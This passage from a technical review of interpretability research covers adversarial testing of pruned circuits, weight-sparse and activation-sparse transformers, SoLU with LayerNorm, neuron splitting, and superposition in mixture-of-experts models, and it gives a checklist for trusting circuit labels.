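Bushnaq and colleagues also found a case in which ordinary removal led to the wrong conclusion about what causes a model's prediction. On a prompt that needs a closing angle bracket, removing certain outputs of the second attention layer from the full model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. In a pruned circuit with everything else removed, removing the same outputs left the probability at about 1. With the adversary, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the full model's result.

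The adversary needs limits, however, especially if a network has superposition. If 1,000 inactive circuits each add 0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random, their sum is typically about 0.3 in either direction, which may be harmless. But an adversary that removes only the circuits that add −0.01 leaves a total of about 5.

To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use the same choice for a whole batch of inputs, so that it finds systematic faults rather than noise on one input. They don't know how robust a decomposition needs to be to this search. Their own decomposition withstands about 20 steps reasonably well but fails badly after 160.

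No one seems to have published this test for a weight-sparse transformer. Adding it to Drori's comparison would show whether sparse models still have smaller circuits when the circuits must pass an adversarial test.

### Circuits extracted in other ways

Other studies from 2026 avoid training switches directly on the task. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary dense model and approximates each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Each coordinate between the two matrices becomes a unit with few connections.

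They rank the units by estimated effect on the task, keep the top ones as the circuit, and set the rest to their average values. They then test the circuit on new prompts, first keeping only its units and then removing only those units. Their circuits reached the same scores with fewer connections than circuits found by breaking up the same models in other ways.

Ranking gives much less freedom to find combinations that happen to cancel, so these circuits may be less prone to the faults Drori found. Drori expects the same of attribution graphs, which also don't optimise the task loss directly, but hasn't tested it. However, Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned pruning than with ranking. Some of that advantage in size could come from the search rather than from a better description of the network. Yan and colleagues take their averages from the task's own prompts, so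 these averages could also hide a context unit that is always on during the task.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a story model with dense weights but only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. They added neurons to a circuit one by one, keeping several promising candidates at each step, and set all other neurons to zero. Zero is a natural choice because nearly every neuron is already at zero on any given token.

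For a prompt about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 neurons recovered 95 per cent of the probability of "eat". Removing them left 20 per cent of it, so other neurons could still partly predict the word. For 14 of 15 more prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached the same 95 per cent, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prompt, an even narrower context than one of the Python tasks.

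Comparisons between sparse and dense models need care because a less faithful circuit can be smaller. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, found that the same penalty on size leads to circuits of different fidelity in different models, so it compares circuits only at equal fidelity. It also counts the nodes that appear in at least 90 per cent of a model's circuits for different image classes. A similar count across Python tasks would identify shared nodes to examine for reuse.

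### Before trusting a label from a pruned circuit

1. Record every kept node's activations in the full and pruned models on the same prompts. Compare the actual values as well as their correlation, because a shift like the one suggested for node 1651 leaves the correlation on names at 1. If the two models disagree, the label should describe the full one.
2. Prune with at least ten random seeds and compare which nodes and rules recur. If 30 per cent of runs would find a different rule, ten runs will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time.
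3. Test each circuit on prompts outside the pruning data, especially where two plausible rules give different answers. To look for other meanings of a unit, run the full model on other kinds of text, because the pruned one has frozen many of the inputs that could reveal them.
4. Prune for a nonsense task with the same prompts, settings and target loss but arbitrary answers. If its circuit is about as small as the real one, the size of the real circuit is no evidence that the network works that way.

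## What to change when a unit is found to be reused

A builder who finds reused units can change the activation function, widen the network, let fewer units be active at once, or run only part of the network on each input. These changes tend to make units easier to label. But if the network still has to represent as many features as before, the sharing may move to a part of the network that the change doesn't affect.

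### An activation function that may have hidden features

This seems to have happened with the softmax linear unit, or SoLU. Most activation functions treat each neuron separately. SoLU, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, introduced to make neurons more interpretable, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, so (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors giving each feature its own neuron.

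SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a normalisation step, straight after SoLU removed this loss in performance. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's average and divides by its standard deviation, so the output doesn't depend on the vector's scale. The researchers came to suspect that LayerNorm restored features SoLU had suppressed.

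To see how, suppose feature A has the first of four neurons to itself, while feature B is spread over the last two:

| Active | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0.37, 0.37) | (−1, −1, 1, 1) |
| A and B | (4, 0, 1, 1) | (3.58, 0, 0.04, 0.04) | (1.73, −0.60, −0.57, −0.57) |

Someone who inspects the neurons after SoLU will see A clearly and may dismiss B as noise. After LayerNorm, the two vectors have the same length, so later layers receive B at full strength, but B almost disappears when A is also active. Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features like these, and that the spread-out ones matter mainly when no feature with its own neuron is active.

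The direct evidence for this is fairly thin. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to occur on unrelated text. But this was only one neuron, and the sorting wasn't blind. The recovery in performance is also suggestive, although LayerNorm may have helped in other ways, such as by making training easier.

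In blind ratings, the share of neurons that seemed interpretable rose from about 35 to 60 per cent in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33 to 42 per cent in a 64-layer model. The raters saw only each neuron's strongest activations, before LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues have since become more pessimistic about this measure, particularly for networks designed to have clean strong activations. Such a network can score well even if its neurons have other meanings, as long as those meanings produce only weak activations.

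Weight-sparse transformers also rescale the residual stream before each read, so a small value in the stream may still matter. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by defining their read nodes after the rescaling. In any new design, a researcher should inspect a unit's values after the last rescaling before each read.

### More units for the same number of weights

Widening a weight-sparse transformer without adding nonzero weights made it more capable and easier to interpret. One reason is that the pattern of connections can store information. Choosing which 0.9 million of 7.4 million weights are nonzero takes about 4.4 bits per nonzero weight, while choosing them from 1.9 billion takes about 12.5 bits.

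Gao and colleagues think that removing the remaining superposition might take a width in the millions. The number of nonzero weights would then have to grow too, because every channel needs at least one weight to write to it and one to read from it. A million channels would need at least 2 million nonzero weights, more than twice the total in the sparsest models.

Informal evidence suggests that larger networks replace general units with more specific ones. Elhage and colleagues found a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small SoLU model, and separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one. They also found three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. A network with too few units might use one neuron for "die" and identify the language in later layers.

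*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of width more carefully. In its simplest task, a network receives 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four and must answer yes if all the inputs in at least one group are on. Each group counts as one feature.

The researchers trained a network with eight neurons, then replaced each neuron with two copies and divided its inputs between them. They removed the smallest weights to offset the copies' extra output weights, and continued training. The original network was 78.7 per cent accurate. Dividing the inputs at random raised accuracy to 88.7 per cent, and keeping each group of inputs together raised it to 99.4 per cent.

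Two features can interfere when the same neuron reads all the inputs of both. By the paper's estimate, randomly splitting each neuron's inputs between two copies makes this 128 times rarer for groups of four, but it also breaks up the groups. If each copy gets 16 inputs, each original neuron has only about a 10 per cent chance of keeping a given group together in one copy. With eight original neurons, about 43 per cent of the groups would have no copy that reads all four of their inputs, which may be why the random split did worse.

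Kong and colleagues also measured each feature's capacity, the share of a dimension it has to itself. Each feature in the earlier triangle of three features in two dimensions has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two-thirds. Splitting neurons increased the total capacity, and larger increases went with larger gains in accuracy.

Networks with as many neurons and nonzero weights as the split networks, but with overlapping inputs, generally did worse, so width alone was not enough. The gains from splitting were largest in narrow networks and shrank once there were enough neurons for the task. The study covers small networks and image classifiers but no transformers. Because its features can be active at the same time, it shows that splitting reduces interference in general, but does not show that splitting removes reuse across contexts.

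### Splitting a reused unit

The same method could repair a single unit. Suppose a unit has one meaning in strings and another in comments, and each meaning has four input weights and feeds three later neurons. Each of those six neurons also needs a weight from a context unit, so the total is 8 input weights + 6 output weights + 6 context weights = 20. Two separate units would need only 8 + 6 = 14, because the later neurons would no longer need the context.

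The result is different if both meanings depend on the same four inputs. The shared unit needs 4 + 6 + 6 = 16 weights. Two separate units also need 16, because each requires all four inputs and a weight from the context unit. Splitting moves the gate from the readers to the units. The network still depends on context, but each unit now has one meaning, so a label based on any text will be right on all text.

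Later training could undo the repair, partly because sharing units can still save weights in long chains. Kong and colleagues usually kept the pattern of nonzero weights fixed after splitting, but the training rule for weight-sparse transformers reselects the pattern after every update. A builder should either freeze the connections around the new units or repeat the checks after training.

### Eight active neurons out of 8,192

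SoLU shrinks weak activations, but the story model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps only 8 neurons active per layer and sets the rest to exactly zero, so later normalisation cannot restore them.

To measure interpretability, the researchers had a language model describe each of 100 random neurons based on its strongest activations. The model then used each description to predict whether the neuron was active in each of 20 new examples, half of which activated it.

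| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.500 |
| Dense, equal loss | 0.605 |
| Dense, equal width | 0.667 |
| 8 active neurons per layer | 0.866 |

The dense model of equal width also has 8,192 neurons per layer, so most of the improvement comes from the limit on activations.

This test is not very sensitive to reuse. If a description missed a second meaning behind 3 of the 10 active examples but every other prediction was right, the neuron would still score 0.85. The average of 0.866 could come from neurons with sizeable second meanings, or from neurons with one meaning and imperfect descriptions. The researchers also inspected 20 random neurons by hand at several activation levels and found that each responded to a specific concept, which is better evidence.

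The limit also raises the loss less than one might expect. According to a formula fitted to 35 models, making the layers about 2.3 times wider offsets the increase from reducing the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8. However, wider layers eventually waste neurons. With 8 active, the share that almost never fired rose from 3.5 per cent at 8,192 neurons to 22.9 per cent at 16,384.

### Compressing a sparse layer

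Korznikov and colleagues then created superposition deliberately. They trained a layer of 1,024 dense neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, whose 8,192 neurons served as known features. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the dense neurons' activations over the tokens where it was active, and about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of the total. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each dense neuron's activity, which is consistent with the first figure, since 8,192 × 20/1,024 is 160.

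One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles. The first predicted body parts after "own", the second predicted verbs after "they", the third predicted "again" or "in" after "together", and the fourth predicted time expressions after "upon". The current word is different in each case, so the four roles never occur at the same position. A researcher who saw this dense neuron only after "upon" would probably label it a time neuron. Later layers presumably distinguish the roles by which other dense neurons are active, without needing a separate context unit.

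Sparse neurons that were often active together also mapped to more similar sets of dense neurons. This seems to conflict with the argument that features avoid sharing a unit if they must be active together. But part of the result follows from the measure, because two sparse neurons active on exactly the same tokens would have identical averages however the dense layer represented them.

### The residual stream remains crowded

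Limiting the number of active neurons doesn't remove superposition from the rest of the network. In the story model, attention and the residual stream stay dense, and the stream has only 256 channels. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write to the stream in 8,192 directions, which can't all be orthogonal in 256 dimensions. If each direction has length one, Shi and colleagues' lower limit on overlap implies that the root-mean-square dot product between them is at least 0.06. This overlap may cause little interference when only eight neurons are active at a time.

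Adding such a strict limit to a weight-sparse transformer may not help either. Gao and colleagues found that too much activation sparsity worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability, and that sparse weights allow more units to be active without becoming polysemantic. But they didn't test a strict limit on neurons alone, with a milder one elsewhere.

Another option is to limit what the neurons can read from the stream. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) placed a bottleneck before each layer of neurons in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The bottleneck replaces the stream's vector with a sum of a few directions from a long, fixed list. The neurons read only this sum, so a researcher can record every direction that affects them.

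The directions still overlap, but the design limits the dot product between any two to about 0.045 in a stream of 2,048 channels. Superposition therefore remains, but in a known set of directions. The larger model took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as a dense model of similar ability, far less than weight-sparse training requires. Attention still reads the stream without a bottleneck.

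Mack and colleagues also found that the positive and negative activations of a direction usually stood for unrelated concepts. Their bottleneck selects directions by the absolute size of their activations, as AbsTopK does in weight-sparse transformers. This is fairly direct evidence that networks will use one unit for two concepts, one per sign, when activations can be negative. Mack and colleagues count the two signs as separate features. A builder could instead allow only positive activations, which would force the network to use two units.

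### Running only part of the network

In a mixture-of-experts model, features that the router sends to different experts (groups of neurons) can't interfere with each other inside those experts. Gao and colleagues suggest that this could let a network have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition, because each input would use only some of those weights.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the idea in toy models that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions in total. One model was dense, and the others divided the 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The number of features represented per dimension was highest in the dense model and fell as experts were added.

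However, the models with experts reduced superposition largely by representing fewer features. They tended towards one feature per dimension, or about 20 of the 100 features. The dense model represented more features and had a lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean only that features overlap less, so a single neuron could still respond to several features.

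Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a theoretical model that has no superposition inside any expert because every possible combination of active features has its own expert. With 100 features, two active at a time, this would take 4,950 experts. Much of the difficulty would move to the router, which would have to recognise every combination.

The toy models also lack a shared residual stream. Their output has a separate coordinate for each feature, whereas the experts in a transformer all write to the same stream. Two features could therefore be separate inside their experts and still overlap in the stream.

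Evidence from real models is mixed. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) reports results from simple classifiers trained to detect 58 concepts from a few neurons at a time in 12 language models. Classifiers that used a single neuron usually detected concepts better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, especially when the router selected a smaller share of the experts.

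However, the comparison favours experts. For each concept, the researchers chose the best expert in the best layer and used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. This limited range of text can itself make a neuron look selective.

This selection can also affect the F1 score, which combines the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct with the share of positive cases it detects. The samples began with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, but the router could change that balance among the tokens it sent to each expert. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens were positive, a classifier that labelled every token positive would score 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

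Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that experts are themselves reused for unrelated purposes. For each expert in two models, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and grouped the features by the similarity of their descriptions. On average, an expert's 20 features fell into about 11 of roughly 50 groups, compared with one group if they shared a single broad topic and about 17 if they were chosen at random.

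The researchers propose that an expert performs different computations depending on the kind of input. Unrelated inputs rarely occur together, so they interfere little inside the expert, just as they would in a single reused unit. Training also usually rewards the router for spreading tokens evenly across experts, which can split text about one subject among several.

Descriptions can make one role look like several, as with the image neuron for vertical rails. For example, an expert that closes brackets in code, mathematics and prose might cover three groups. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. But they labelled experts from text where the expert's output had a large effect, while Lasy and colleagues looked at what made the router select an expert. The router could select an expert in many contexts even if its output has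 a large effect in only a few, so the two findings may be compatible.

A router also makes the computation depend on context, because it can send the same token through different weights in different texts. But researchers can record which experts a router chose, which is easier than finding a gate hidden among ordinary weights. That record doesn't show whether a neuron inside an expert still has a different meaning for each kind of text the router sends it.

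Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with sparse weights. Each neuron in an expert would then have few connections and process a limited range of text, so a researcher checking it for reuse would have fewer contexts to compare.
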